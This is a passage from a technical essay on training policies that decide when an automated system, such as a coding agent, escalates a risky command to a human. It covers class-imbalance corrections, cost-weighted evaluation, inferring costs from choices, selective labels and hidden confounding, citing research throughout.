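The most common fix is to balance the training data. A builder can discard harmless cases (undersampling), duplicate costly ones (oversampling), or create artificial costly cases. SMOTE, the best-known method for creating them, picks a costly case and one of the five costly cases nearest to it, then places a new case at a random point on the line between the two.

SMOTE works poorly when the escalated cases involve different kinds of danger. It creates synthetic examples by interpolating between an escalated case and one of its nearest escalated neighbors, typically five. If a kind of danger has only five examples, each has just four neighbors of the same kind, so the fifth must be of a different kind. SMOTE may then interpolate between a deleted branch and a leaked token, which produces a point that doesn't correspond to any real command.

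All three methods make costly cases look more common than they are. Balancing the running example multiplies the odds of harm by 999, so a case with a true risk of 0.1% appears to have a 50% risk. If someone applies the correct 0.1% threshold to these inflated figures, the policy escalates any case with a true risk above about one in a million, which is probably nearly all of them.

Balancing and then keeping the default 50% cutoff makes the policy behave more sensibly, escalating every case with a risk above the base rate. In the running example this happens to be the right rule, because the base rate and the cost threshold are both 0.1%. If a miss cost $100,000 instead of $10,000, the threshold should fall to 0.01%, but the balanced model would still escalate only cases above 0.1%.

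van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured the distortion in simulated patients. They compared logistic regression on the original data with the same method after undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE. When 1% of patients had the condition, balancing inflated the odds by a factor of about 90 or more, so a true risk of 1% came out near 50%. None of the three methods systematically improved the ranking of patients by risk.

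They then tried the models on data from 3,369 women with ovarian tumors, 20% of which were malignant. With a 50% cutoff, the ordinary model caught 31% of the malignant tumors in the test set. Balancing the data raised this to roughly 70–75%. Lowering the cutoff to 19.2%, the share of malignant tumors in the training data, raised it to the same range with a similar number of false alarms, and left the predicted probabilities unchanged.

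Later work mostly supports this. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained published medical models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients. Balancing the training data did not systematically improve ranking and generally made the probabilities worse. In the one clear exception, predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, undersampling improved the ranking but increased the average squared error of the probabilities about sevenfold. The model trained without balancing was also badly calibrated for that task, so leaving the data unbalanced does not guarantee good probabilities.

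Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, is more favorable to SMOTE. Liu found that in models built from many decision trees, SMOTE damaged calibration only slightly and usually improved ranking enough to outweigh the damage. Undersampling did much more harm. In a dataset with 70 common cases for each rare one, it raised the average calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395, largely because it left so little training data.

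Researchers disagree about how well a builder can repair the probabilities afterwards. Liu reports that one recalibration step, which maps the model's scores back to observed frequencies, removes the damage. Andersen and colleagues cite simulations in which standard recalibration did not fully work. In either case, recalibration at a threshold of 0.1% needs new costly cases, and the builder had too few to begin with.

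Enthusiasm for resampling may also come partly from how researchers test it. Intharah and colleagues found that new variants of SMOTE beat the original in 79% of the decided comparisons in their inventors' own papers, while independent studies found that the gains shrank with strong models and well-chosen thresholds. They also estimate that in 37% of applications, researchers resample the data before splitting off a test set. Artificial cases in the training set can then be derived from cases in the test set, which inflates the results.

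None of this evidence covers cases as rare as those in the running example. The simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues go no lower than a base rate of 1%, and the rarest outcome in Andersen and colleagues' data occurs in just under 2% of cases. The arithmetic of inflated odds applies at any base rate, but resampling might affect ranking differently when a log has only a handful of rare cases.

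### Weights that fade

Class weights leave the log unchanged and make each error on a rare case count more during training. In logistic regression, giving a case a weight of 10 has the same effect as including it ten times, so weights inflate the probabilities just as oversampling does.

Importance weights may do very little in large neural networks. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures, using weights that favored either class by up to 256 to 1. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, networks with very different weights assigned about the same share of pictures to each class. Randomly flipping 5% of the labels made no real difference, which suggests that the effect of the weights would still fade if the human choices were inconsistent.

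This happens because these networks are overparameterized, meaning they have enough capacity to fit every training example. Once a network has done so, there are no errors left for the importance weights to trade off. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) shows formally that, in the simplest setting, training moves toward the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. That boundary depends on where the examples lie, so counting one of them ten times does not move it.

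The practical risk is smaller for a builder who fine-tunes a language model. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognize paraphrases, and the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle. People normally fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, so the weights would still have some effect, but its size would depend on when training stopped. A penalty on large parameters (L2 regularization) also preserved part of the effect. Neither the stopping point nor the penalty has any obvious connection to the cost of a miss, so it is hard to know what weighting the finished model really reflects.

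Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, reply that the weights lose their effect because of the usual loss function, whose penalty on an example shrinks exponentially as the model becomes more confident of the right answer. When they used a penalty that shrinks more slowly, the weights kept their effect even in networks that fit every example. Test accuracy was up to 9% higher than with the usual loss and the same kind of weighting. This is a good answer to Byrd and Lipton, but accuracy does not show whether the probabilities would be good enough for a threshold of 0.1%.

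### Logit adjustment and moving the threshold

Logit adjustment adds a constant to the model's log-odds, or logit, to account for how common each class is. King and Zeng give an early version for logistic regression trained on a sample with too many rare events. If t is the true share of events and s is their share in the training sample, the correction is to subtract

ln[ ((1 − t) / t) × (s / (1 − s)) ].

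When the running example is balanced, t is 0.001 and s is 0.5, so the correction is ln(999), or about 6.9. It exactly undoes the inflation from balancing if the model has the right form and the builder knows the true base rate. Liu found that this kind of correction works for undersampling but not for SMOTE, because SMOTE also changes what the rare cases look like.

Some newer methods build the constant into training instead. Wang and colleagues point out that under the usual loss its effect fades, as the effect of class weights does, unless the builder stops training early or uses regularization.

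When the builder applies the constant after training, it shifts every case by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. With two classes, this produces the same decisions as moving the threshold, which is simpler and does not disturb the probabilities. Andersen and colleagues recommend moving the threshold, along with training on the original data and checking calibration. Moving the threshold is also the best first step for an escalation policy.

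### Imbalance among experts

Recent research on learning to defer uses "imbalance" in a different sense, to mean that one expert is the best choice for most inputs. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies a router that learns to send each input to one of several fixed experts, which may be models or people. The router's loss is the cost of using the chosen expert plus a penalty if its answer is wrong. With this imbalance, the router learns to choose that one expert nearly every time and underuses the specialists.

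How often the human is the right choice can differ greatly from how often harm occurs. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 cases in the running example each have a 1% chance of harm, and the rest are almost perfectly safe. Acting on one of the 5,000 costs $100 on average and a human review costs $10, so the human is the right choice for all of them, or 5% of cases. Only about 50 cases, or 0.05%, would cause harm.

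Cortes and colleagues argue that oversampling and class weights fit this problem poorly, because they act on the labels of the cases, while the imbalance is in how often each expert is chosen. Their method, MILD, first converts the costs into a target for each pair of input and expert, giving lower-cost experts a larger share. It then sets a separate margin for each expert, which is how far the expert's score must exceed the runner-up's before the training penalty disappears. The method can therefore treat commonly and rarely chosen experts differently without changing how often each input appears.

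MILD outperformed the earlier method on four image datasets and on a task that routed exam questions to language models. In the routing task, the earlier method overused an expensive general model and underused small, cheap ones. An escalation policy that never calls a person has the opposite problem, because the person is the expensive expert.

MILD could in principle correct either mistake, but it requires the cost of using each expert on every training case. Researchers can measure these costs by running all the models on the same questions, but a log of human choices doesn't show what would have happened if the person had chosen differently.

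## Why does agreeing with the log not prevent expensive mistakes?

Suppose a builder is choosing between four policies for the running example. One never escalates, one always escalates, and one copies the log perfectly. The fourth, a risk-based policy, escalates the 10,000 cases with the highest estimated risk and catches 80 of the 100 costly cases. People had escalated 1,000 of those 10,000 cases.

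| Policy | Agreement with the log | Cost of reviews | Cost of misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 97% | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always escalate | 3% | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Perfect copy of the log | 100% | $30,000 | $860,000 | $890,000 |
| Risk-based | 89% | $100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |

The risk-based policy differs from the log in 11,000 cases, escalating 9,000 that people did not escalate and acting on 2,000 that they did. It matches the log less often than a policy that never escalates, but costs less than a third as much.

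A policy with perfect foresight would escalate only the 100 costly cases, at a total cost of $1,000. It would agree with the log 96.9% of the time, which is less often than a policy that never escalates, so a builder who compared the two by agreement would prefer the one that never escalates.

The table assumes that reviewers resolve every case correctly. If they stop only some of the harms that reach them, the risk-based policy still beats the perfect copy as long as they stop more than about 11%. The testers in Anthropic's study were only slightly above that threshold, refusing 13.6% of dangerous commands. With reviewers like them, both policies would cost about $1 million, so escalation is only worth paying for if reviewers check cases more carefully than someone clicking through prompts.

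### Equal weight for every disagreement

Imitation learning gives each of the 100,000 cases the same weight. The 86 costly cases that people missed make up 97% of the perfect copy's cost but less than 0.1% of the cases. People chose "act" in all 86, so training penalises a model for escalating any of them. The risk-based policy escalates at least 66 of them. Each of those catches saves nearly $10,000, but training penalises it as much as a false alarm.

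Correct labels would not fully solve this, because counting errors equally is right only if they cost the same. A false alarm wastes the cost of one review, r. A miss costs H when a review would have cost r, so the avoidable loss is H − r. These losses are equal only when H = 2r, so choosing the more likely label is right when a review costs $10 and a miss costs $20, but in the running example a miss costs $10,000.

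In *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models*, Sayin, Yang and colleagues similarly show that when a person can take over uncertain cases, comparing models by accuracy sets the relative cost of errors to zero, although it appears to avoid choosing a cost. This can lead a company to pick a model that does more harm than good.

Equal weighting causes a further problem when each action affects later decisions. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, describe a model learning to drive near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert steers straight ahead, which is very easy to imitate. A method that counts only disagreements may therefore learn to drive off the cliff immediately.

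Their alternative trains on the cost-to-go, the total cost expected after an action if the expert takes over from there. It measures this by interrupting the model at a random moment, trying an action, and recording what happens as the expert continues. Even a crude estimate can help, but a log of past choices doesn't contain these trials.

The cost-to-go can also be too low, because it is based on the expert's skill. In another of their examples, the expert takes a short road between two cliffs. The model learns to take the same road, although it can't stay on that road and could have taken a longer, safer one. Similarly, a coding agent might start a risky database migration because an expert could have finished it safely.

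### When errors fall on cheap cases

Weighting all errors equally matters less if a model makes most of its mistakes where they cost little. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, found this pattern in several datasets. They measured normalized excess cost, the cost of a model's errors divided by the cost of getting every case wrong. If all errors cost the same, this equals the error rate. A model that flagged toxic comments had an error rate of 5.3% but a normalized excess cost of 1.8%, because it mostly erred on comments that annotators disagreed about. The gap was smaller for a model that distinguished wild plants from cultivated ones, with an error rate of 11.7% and a normalized excess cost of 10.4%.

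In the running example, the gap goes the other way for every policy that misses most of the costly cases.

| Policy | Cases with the wrong action | Normalized excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 0.1% | 50% |
| Perfect copy of the log | 3.1% | 44% |
| Risk-based | 9.9% | 15% |

Never escalating is the right action in 99.9% of cases, yet it costs as much as tossing a coin for each one.

The results differ because the costs come from different sources. For the toxic comments, Kang and Mussmann derived them from the annotators' votes. An error has a high cost if the annotators agree ten to nothing and a low cost if they split six to four. This is reasonable when the annotators can see everything that matters, but the method repeats any errors they share. For example, if everyone approves a setup script that contains hidden malicious code, the method would treat stopping the script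 as a high-cost mistake.

### Costs that vary from case to case

The running example gives every miss the same cost, but real losses vary widely. In *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020) set the cost of a missed fraud equal to the amount transferred, so the threshold for review depends on the transfer. If a review costs €10, the threshold is a 1% probability of fraud for a €1,000 transfer and 10% for a €100 one.

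One dataset contains 492 frauds among 284,807 card transactions, and about a third of the frauds were for less than €1.10. Catching all of these small frauds would save less than €200 but cost about €1,600 in reviews, so a policy could catch a third of all frauds and lose money. This estimate may understate the value of stopping small frauds, since some are tests that come before a large purchase.

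The usual training objective for logistic regression penalises a missed €1 fraud as much as a missed €10,000 one. Most methods for learning to defer have the same limitation. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, point out that these methods minimise the number of errors and so do not directly apply when costs vary by type of error or by case.

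The problem is most severe when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning a few very large losses make up much of the total. Suppose the worst 20% of costly cases cause 80% of the losses, and the same split holds within that 20%, and so on. The worst 4% then cause 64% of the losses, and the worst 0.8%, or about one case in a log with 100 costly cases, cause 51%.

For example, suppose 99 of the 100 costly cases lose $1,000 each and the last loses $901,000, so the total is still $1,000,000. A policy that catches only the 99 smaller cases has a miss rate of 1% but leaves about 90% of the losses. Catching only the largest case instead would raise the miss rate to 99% but reduce the losses to about 10% of the total.

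A log can easily lack the largest case. The average loss would then appear to be $1,000 instead of $10,000, and the builder would set the threshold at 1% instead of 0.1%. Even with that case in the log, the right threshold for similar cases would be about 0.001%, and no log of 100,000 cases can measure a risk that small. It is often easier to judge how much an action could destroy than how likely it is to go wrong, so the builder should probably set the limits for the most destructive actions by hand.

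### What choices reveal about costs

A log may not record costs, but people's choices give some information about them. Someone who escalates at a 1% risk of harm but acts without escalating at 0.9% is behaving as if a miss cost about 100 times as much as a review. Inferring costs from choices is called inverse decision theory.

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, worked out when this is possible. Their method takes the probability of harm in each case and looks for the point at which the person switches from acting to escalating. If the person weighs risks correctly, the number of choices needed to locate the threshold to within a distance ε, with a chance of error of at most δ, is

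m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c × ε),

where p_c × ε is the share of cases that lie within ε of the threshold on each side. Suppose 1% of cases lie within 0.05 percentage points above the threshold and another 1% lie within the same distance below it. About 370 choices are then enough to locate the threshold that precisely with 95% confidence.

That is a small number for a log of 100,000 cases. But the method requires the true probability of harm in each case, and a builder who knew those probabilities would already have most of what an escalation policy needs.

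Laidlaw and Russell also consider people who do not weigh every risk correctly.

| Situation | Can the costs be recovered? |
|---|---|
| The person weighs risks correctly and some cases lie near the threshold | Yes |
| The person ignores some information, and the builder knows which | Yes, if some cases lie near the threshold that results |
| The person ignores some information, and the builder does not know which | Yes, with more data and further assumptions |
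| Every case is clearly safe or clearly harmful | No |
| The builder knows only that the person's choices are nearly optimal | No |

Choices in clear-cut cases reveal little about people's priorities, because people would make the same choice whatever their priorities were. Nobody would quarantine a traveller whose perfectly accurate test came back negative. The decision about a traveller with symptoms and no test result is more informative, because it depends on how someone weighs public health against personal freedom. A log in which people escalate only obvious disasters therefore provides little evidence of how much worse they consider a missed escalation than an unnecessary one.

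Near-optimal choices can also fail to show which threshold a person uses. If few cases lie between two thresholds, using the wrong one adds little to the average cost, so a person whose choices are nearly optimal could be using either.

The running example shows how misleading such an inference can be. People escalated 3,000 cases, of which 14 (0.47%) were costly, and let 97,000 through, of which 86 (0.09%) were costly. If they had escalated exactly the cases above some threshold, that threshold would lie between these two rates, implying a cost ratio between about 214 and 1,128. That range includes the correct value of 1,000. The same rates could also come from people who approved most prompts without reading them, so a builder could be wrong to conclude that these people understood the stakes and had little information.

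### Beliefs, skill and incentives

Choices reflect beliefs as well as costs. A user who approves a risky command may think it is safe, or may know the risk and not mind if something breaks. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) describes it as well known that ordinary choice data cannot reveal people's beliefs without the strong assumption that their preferences stay the same whatever turns out to be true.

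Rambachan proves a similar result for judges making pretrial release decisions in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2022). Without further assumptions, any pattern of decisions can be consistent with accurate beliefs, because the judge may have unusual priorities or private information. To test for mistakes, Rambachan assumes that some characteristics, such as a record of missed court dates, affect only a judge's beliefs about risk. Because judges were assigned to cases almost at random, Rambachan can also put limits on estimates of how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

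Under those assumptions, at least 20% of the New York City judges studied made systematic mistakes in predicting who would fail to appear in court. Their predictions differed too little between low-risk and high-risk defendants, and the evidence came from defendants at the extremes of predicted risk. This is discouraging for imitation learning, since an escalation policy must judge the highest-risk cases well.

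Differences in skill can also look like differences in priorities. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases, the opposite of what would be expected if all radiologists were equally skilled. Less skilled radiologists were worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones, so it made sense for them to diagnose more patients to be safe.

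Patients reached radiologists more or less at random, which let the researchers estimate the radiologists' skill and priorities separately. On average, radiologists acted as if a missed pneumonia was 8.07 times as bad as a needless diagnosis. This means diagnosing any patient with more than about an 11% chance of pneumonia.

Even a good estimate of this kind reflects the priorities of the person who chose, which may differ from the organisation's. A developer working to a deadline is directly affected by any delay, while the employer bears much of the cost of a damaged database. Suppose stopping to check costs a developer $10 worth of time and a serious mistake costs that developer personally $500. The developer's threshold is then 2%, twenty times the organisation's 0.1%, and a policy that faithfully copies the developer's choices will have the same threshold. A hotline screener who expects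 blame for a missed case but none for a needless referral has the opposite bias and will refer too many cases.

An organisation should therefore set its costs directly and use the ratio implied by the log as a check. Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating separate thresholds for different groups of cases to test whether a decision-maker treats them differently. A company could do this to see whether its staff are more cautious with production systems than test systems. If they are not, the company has found a problem with how people approve commands and should not train a model to repeat it.

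### Two situations with the same labels

An ideal annotator, knowing exactly who would have been right, could mark each case in the log "defer" or "do not defer". Charusaie and Samadi (2024) prove in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* that even these labels can be insufficient to make up for the missing costs.

Their counterexample compares two situations. In both, the machine is right in two thirds of cases, and nothing in the input indicates which cases those are. A case gets the label "defer" if the human is right and the machine is wrong.

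| | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2/3 | 0 |
| Only the machine right | 0 | 2/3 |
| Only the human right | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Share of cases labelled "defer" | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Error rate if the machine always defers | 0 | 2/3 |
| Error rate if the machine never defers | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Best policy | Always defer | Never defer |

The labels have the same distribution in both situations, so a model trained on them would learn the same policy in both, even though the best policies are opposites. More data would not help, because the proof holds even with an unlimited number of datasets.

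The labels fail because "do not defer" covers both situation A, where the human would also have been right and deferring does no harm, and situation B, where the human would have been wrong and deferring creates an error. Changing how the annotator labels ties, where the model and the human are both right or both wrong, does not solve the problem. Charusaie and Samadi's Proposition F.2 covers all four ways of labelling ties, and each has its own pair of situations with identical labels and opposite best policies.

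The input to an escalation policy rarely shows who would be right in each case, especially when the harms are rare. If it did, the labels would be enough.

Unequal costs produce the same failure even when the human reviewer is always right. For example, two systems can have identical labels but need opposite policies. In both, 0.05% of cases cause harm, nothing distinguishes those cases in advance, and an annotator has correctly marked each one as needing review. If each harm costs $1,000, acting without review costs an average of $0.50 per case, so a $10 review is never worthwhile. If each harm costs $1,000,000, the average is $500 per case, so the policy should escalate everything.

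Charusaie and Samadi address this by using both the machine's loss and the human's loss in each case, instead of a single label indicating which is smaller.

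## What does the log fail to record about the choice not made?

Charusaie and Samadi's method needs two losses for each case, but a working log contains at most one of them. Each case went only one way, so the log lacks the outcome of the choice not made.

The 100,000 cases in the running example fall into four groups.

| What the person chose | Acting would cause harm | Acting would do no harm |
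|---|---|---|
| Act | 86 cases, on record if someone notices the damage | 96,914 cases, on record as harmless |
| Escalate | 14 cases, no record | 2,986 cases, no record |

For the bottom row, the log records only that there were 3,000 escalations in total and nothing bad happened afterward, so an escalation that saved a database looks the same as one that wasted $10.

If a builder labels every case without recorded damage as harmless, careful reviewing makes dangerous cases look safe. Suppose the log has 1,000 commands of one kind, and a fifth of them would cause harm if run. People stop 990, and 2 of the 10 they approve do damage. The builder counts 2 harms in 1,000 cases and estimates the risk at 0.2% instead of 20%. Leaving out the stopped commands gives the right answer here (2 in 10), but only because the approved commands happen to be as dangerous as the stopped ones.

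The top row is also incomplete, because the log records an approval as a success if nobody noticed the damage. If people notice half of the damage, the estimated risks are half their true size, and a threshold of 0.1% works like one of 0.2%. Some harms are easier to notice than others. A developer will soon notice a deleted branch, but a leaked access token can go undetected for months, so a model trained on outcomes may rate leaks as safer than deletions.

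Missing outcomes matter more for cases a person escalated than for cases where they let the system act. The log doesn't record what harm the system would have done by acting on an escalated case, and the cost rule depends on the probability of that harm. The log also doesn't record what would have happened if an approved case had been escalated, but a builder can estimate this from the cost of a review and how often reviewers catch harm.

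### The asthma rule

In the best-known example of this problem, a US research project in the mid-1990s tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Admitting a patient corresponds to escalating, and treating one at home corresponds to acting.

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight prediction methods on records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. About 11% of the patients had died. The methods performed almost equally well. Among the roughly 30% of test patients that each method rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% had died.

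*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that learned if-then rules from a pneumonia dataset. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern in the data was real, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. According to the paper, hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below average. A policy that followed the rule would have sent them home.

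Rich Caruana worked on the original study, so this is an insider's account. It is plausible, but the paper does not report how many of the asthma patients went to intensive care.

Weighting errors unequally does not solve the problem. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, trained a rule learner to treat wrongly calling a patient low-risk as up to 80 times as bad as the opposite error. At a ratio of 30, the rules classed 1,521 of 4,352 test patients as low-risk, and 15 of them had died. This 1% death rate was what the project's doctors wanted. But every patient in the data had been in hospital, and the doctors needed to know the death rate without hospital care.

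Both 1990s papers acknowledge this. They assume that a patient who is very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home, which is false for a patient whose risk is low because of intensive care. Cooper and colleagues note that randomly assigning patients to hospital or home would produce the ideal data but would be unethical, because some severely ill people would be sent home.

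The project decided against using its neural networks on patients, although they were its most accurate models. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but a person could see the weight and change it. Nobody could check a neural network for similar patterns. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also receive aggressive treatment and so look safe to send home.

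Two decades later, researchers trained a newer kind of readable model on the same 14,199 patients. It learned the asthma pattern again, and also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. Nobody on the original project had noticed either pattern, and people can correct a model by hand only for the errors they recognize. Deleting the asthma column might not be enough either, because a model could partly infer asthma from wheezing, which is also in the data.

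### Outcomes that depend on the decision

Many logs have outcomes for only some cases, and the human choice determines which ones. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem using bail decisions. The court learns whether a defendant comes back only if the judge releases them before trial, so it has no record of what detained defendants would have done.

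Judges release the defendants they consider safe, so the released defendants are not a random sample. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that a model trained only on labelled cases estimates risk for a narrower set of cases than the builder intended. That set contains only the cases that a person had already selected for the decision that reveals the outcome.

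The choice that hides the outcome differs by setting. When a defendant is detained, a command refused or a purchase declined, the log can't show what would have happened if the defendant had been released, the command carried out or the purchase made. At a child-welfare hotline, by contrast, investigating a call shows whether a child was in danger, while closing it usually leaves no outcome in the log.

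Selective labels also make it hard to compare an algorithm with the people it might replace. If the algorithm would release someone whom a judge detained, there is no outcome to score that decision against. Lakkaraju and colleagues, and later Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), got around this by using differences in leniency among judges. Courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants.

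According to Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, the bail studies used a method called contraction to show that algorithms can outperform some judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them fail to return to court. A strict judge releases 80 of 100, and 14 fail to return. Researchers can start with the lenient judge's 90 and treat the 10 with the highest predicted risk as detained. That leaves 80 people, all with known outcomes. If only 11 of them failed to return, the algorithm has beaten the strict judge at the same release rate.

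Contraction can test extra detentions, but it can't test the release of someone even the lenient judge detained. This limit is only partly a problem for escalation policies, which usually need to escalate more often than people did. The risk-based policy in the running example escalates 9,000 cases that people approved, and the log has outcomes for those. It also acts on 2,000 cases that people escalated, for which the log has no outcomes.

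### Bounds from lenient and strict reviewers

Chen and colleagues use differences in reviewers' leniency in a general method for training a model. They treat the reviewer's identity as an instrumental variable, something that affects the decision but has no other connection to the outcome. This works only if reviewers differ in how often they escalate and similar cases reach them at random.

Each reviewer's record then gives a range for the true risk of a given kind of case. The lowest possible risk is the share of the reviewer's cases that were approved and caused harm, which assumes all the escalated cases would have been harmless. The highest adds the share that the reviewer escalated, which assumes they all would have caused harm.

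| Reviewer | Cases escalated | Cases approved that caused harm | Possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 2% | 0.3% | 0.3% to 2.3% |
| Strict | 20% | 0.1% | 0.1% to 20.1% |

If the two reviewers see similar cases, the true risk must lie in both ranges, so it is between 0.3% and 2.3%. That whole range is above the example's threshold of 0.1%, so the policy should escalate this kind of case even though the exact risk is unknown.

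Showing that a kind of case is safe is much harder. The top of the range can't be lower than the share of such cases that the most lenient reviewer escalated. Showing that the risk is below 0.1% therefore requires a reviewer in the log who escalated fewer than one in a thousand of them.

An exact estimate is possible with a stronger assumption. The lenient reviewer approves 98% of cases and the strict one 80%, and the additional 18 percentage points of approvals bring 0.2 points of additional harm. The harm rate among those additional cases is 0.2/18, or about 1.1%. If they are typical, this is the risk for the whole kind. The general formula, for cases with the same recorded features, is

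risk = Cov(approved and harmful, reviewer) / Cov(approved, reviewer),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together.

Chen and colleagues prove that the formula is correct only if, among cases with the same recorded features, the reviewer's influence on the decision is unrelated to how dangerous the case is. They consider this condition too strong for many real settings. It seems unlikely to hold for escalation, because most reviewers would approve a plainly safe command and stop a plainly dangerous one, so who reviews the command matters mainly in borderline cases.

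These methods stop working when all reviewers decide alike. The formula divides zero by zero, and every reviewer gives the same range, so comparing reviewers adds nothing. Many logs also lack random assignment of cases to reviewers. For example, users of a coding agent review only their own commands, and a careless user may work on projects where less can go wrong.

To test both versions, Chen and colleagues took 10,459 home-loan applications with known outcomes, simulated ten loan officers and hid the outcomes of the loans the officers refused. Training with the bounds was more accurate than training on the visible outcomes alone, and the advantage grew as hidden information influenced the officers more. The bounds also did better than the exact formula, even when its assumption held, perhaps because the ratio is hard to estimate. However, the test measured overall accuracy, which is a poor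 measure of performance on rare costly cases.

### Cases that everyone treats alike

Most methods for correcting a biased sample require overlap, which means that each choice has a positive probability in each kind of case. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that overlap often fails under selective labels, because the cases that people find easiest to judge all get the same decision. In New Hampshire, for example, a person arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so a log of bail decisions there may contain no released murder defendants.

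The standard correction is inverse probability weighting, which gives each approved command a weight of 1 divided by its probability of approval. If reviewers approved one in five commands of some kind, each approved command counts as five. This corrects for reviewers approving some kinds of command more often than others, provided the log contains everything that affected both their choices and the outcomes.

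If people approved none of the commands of a given kind, the log has no outcomes to weight. Suppose staff at two companies always stop commands that delete backups, but every such command would have destroyed data at the first company and none would have done any harm at the second. The two logs are identical, so any calculation that uses only the log gives the same answer for both companies and is wrong for at least one. A model will still estimate the risk of these commands, but it will base the estimate on how other kinds of command turned out.

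De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling in the missing outcomes with the experts' judgement. They first train a model to predict the human decision. When the model gives less than a 5% chance of the decision that reveals the outcome, they assume the experts were right and enter the experts' implied prediction as the outcome. They can then apply inverse probability weighting to the remaining cases.

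One study used records from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, taking only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. The data showed whether the authorities placed a child outside the home within two years if a call worker referred the case for investigation, but not if the worker closed the call. The study filled in "no placement" for the kinds of calls that workers almost always closed. This made little difference to the model's overall performance, probably because there were few such calls.

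The method helped much more on partly artificial data, where a model trained only on the visible outcomes had done badly on calls that workers confidently closed. That model's errors showed up only after the researchers added those calls to the test set. The researchers had built these data so that workers' confident decisions were always correct, so the result does not show how often real experts are right when they agree.

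This assumption is riskier in some settings than in others. If reviewers always stop a certain command, entering "harmful" keeps the policy escalating it, which at worst causes many needless reviews. If hotline workers always close a certain kind of call, entering "harmless" teaches the model to close it too, and the model then permanently misses any danger that all the workers overlook. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave shared misconceptions for later work, but they suggest investigating cases where experts nearly always make the same decision and the predictions of a model trained on outcomes conflict with it, since either the experts or the model must be wrong.

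### When the reviewer knew more than the log

Overlap is not enough if reviewers used information that the log lacks. Suppose a log contains 10,000 commands to delete a database table. Of these, 9,900 apply to disposable test copies and are harmless, while 100 apply to live databases and would each cause a $10,000 loss. The developers reviewing them know which is which, but the log doesn't record this. They approve 9,890 of the test commands and 5 of the live ones.

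The log then has 9,895 approvals and 5 harms, an apparent risk of 0.05%. That is below the 0.1% threshold, so a policy trained on these outcomes would act on every delete command. The true risk is 1%, and acting on all of them would cost $1,000,000. Sending them all to the same developers would cost $100,000 in reviews and $50,000 in harms they miss. Reweighting can't correct the estimate, because the commands all look the same in the log and would get the same weight.

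This is hidden confounding, because whether the database is live affects both the person's choice and the harm, but the log doesn't record it. The asthma example is similar if the records show that a patient was in hospital but leave out the intensive care.

Hidden confounding can also make an algorithm look better than the people it would replace. *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2023) gives a small example in which half of the cases benefit from a treatment, and the human can usually tell which ones. The human's average score is −1.2, where lower is better, and treating everyone would average −1.0. But the human mostly treated the cases that would benefit, so the treated cases in the log average −1.6. A builder who used −1.6 as the estimate for treating everyone would replace the human with a worse policy.

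### Two deferral methods for hidden information

Gao and Yin's ConfHAI and the later CARED, from Ghoummaid and Shalit's *When to Act and When to Ask* (2024), both try to avoid this mistake by limiting how much the hidden information could matter. Both use the marginal sensitivity model, which assumes that the odds of a person's choice given everything the person knew differ from the odds given only the log by at most a factor of Λ. If Λ is 1, there is no hidden confounding, and larger values allow for more.

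ConfHAI uses Λ to limit how many cases each logged case could represent. If w is the ordinary weight, 1 divided by the probability of the logged choice, the true weight lies between

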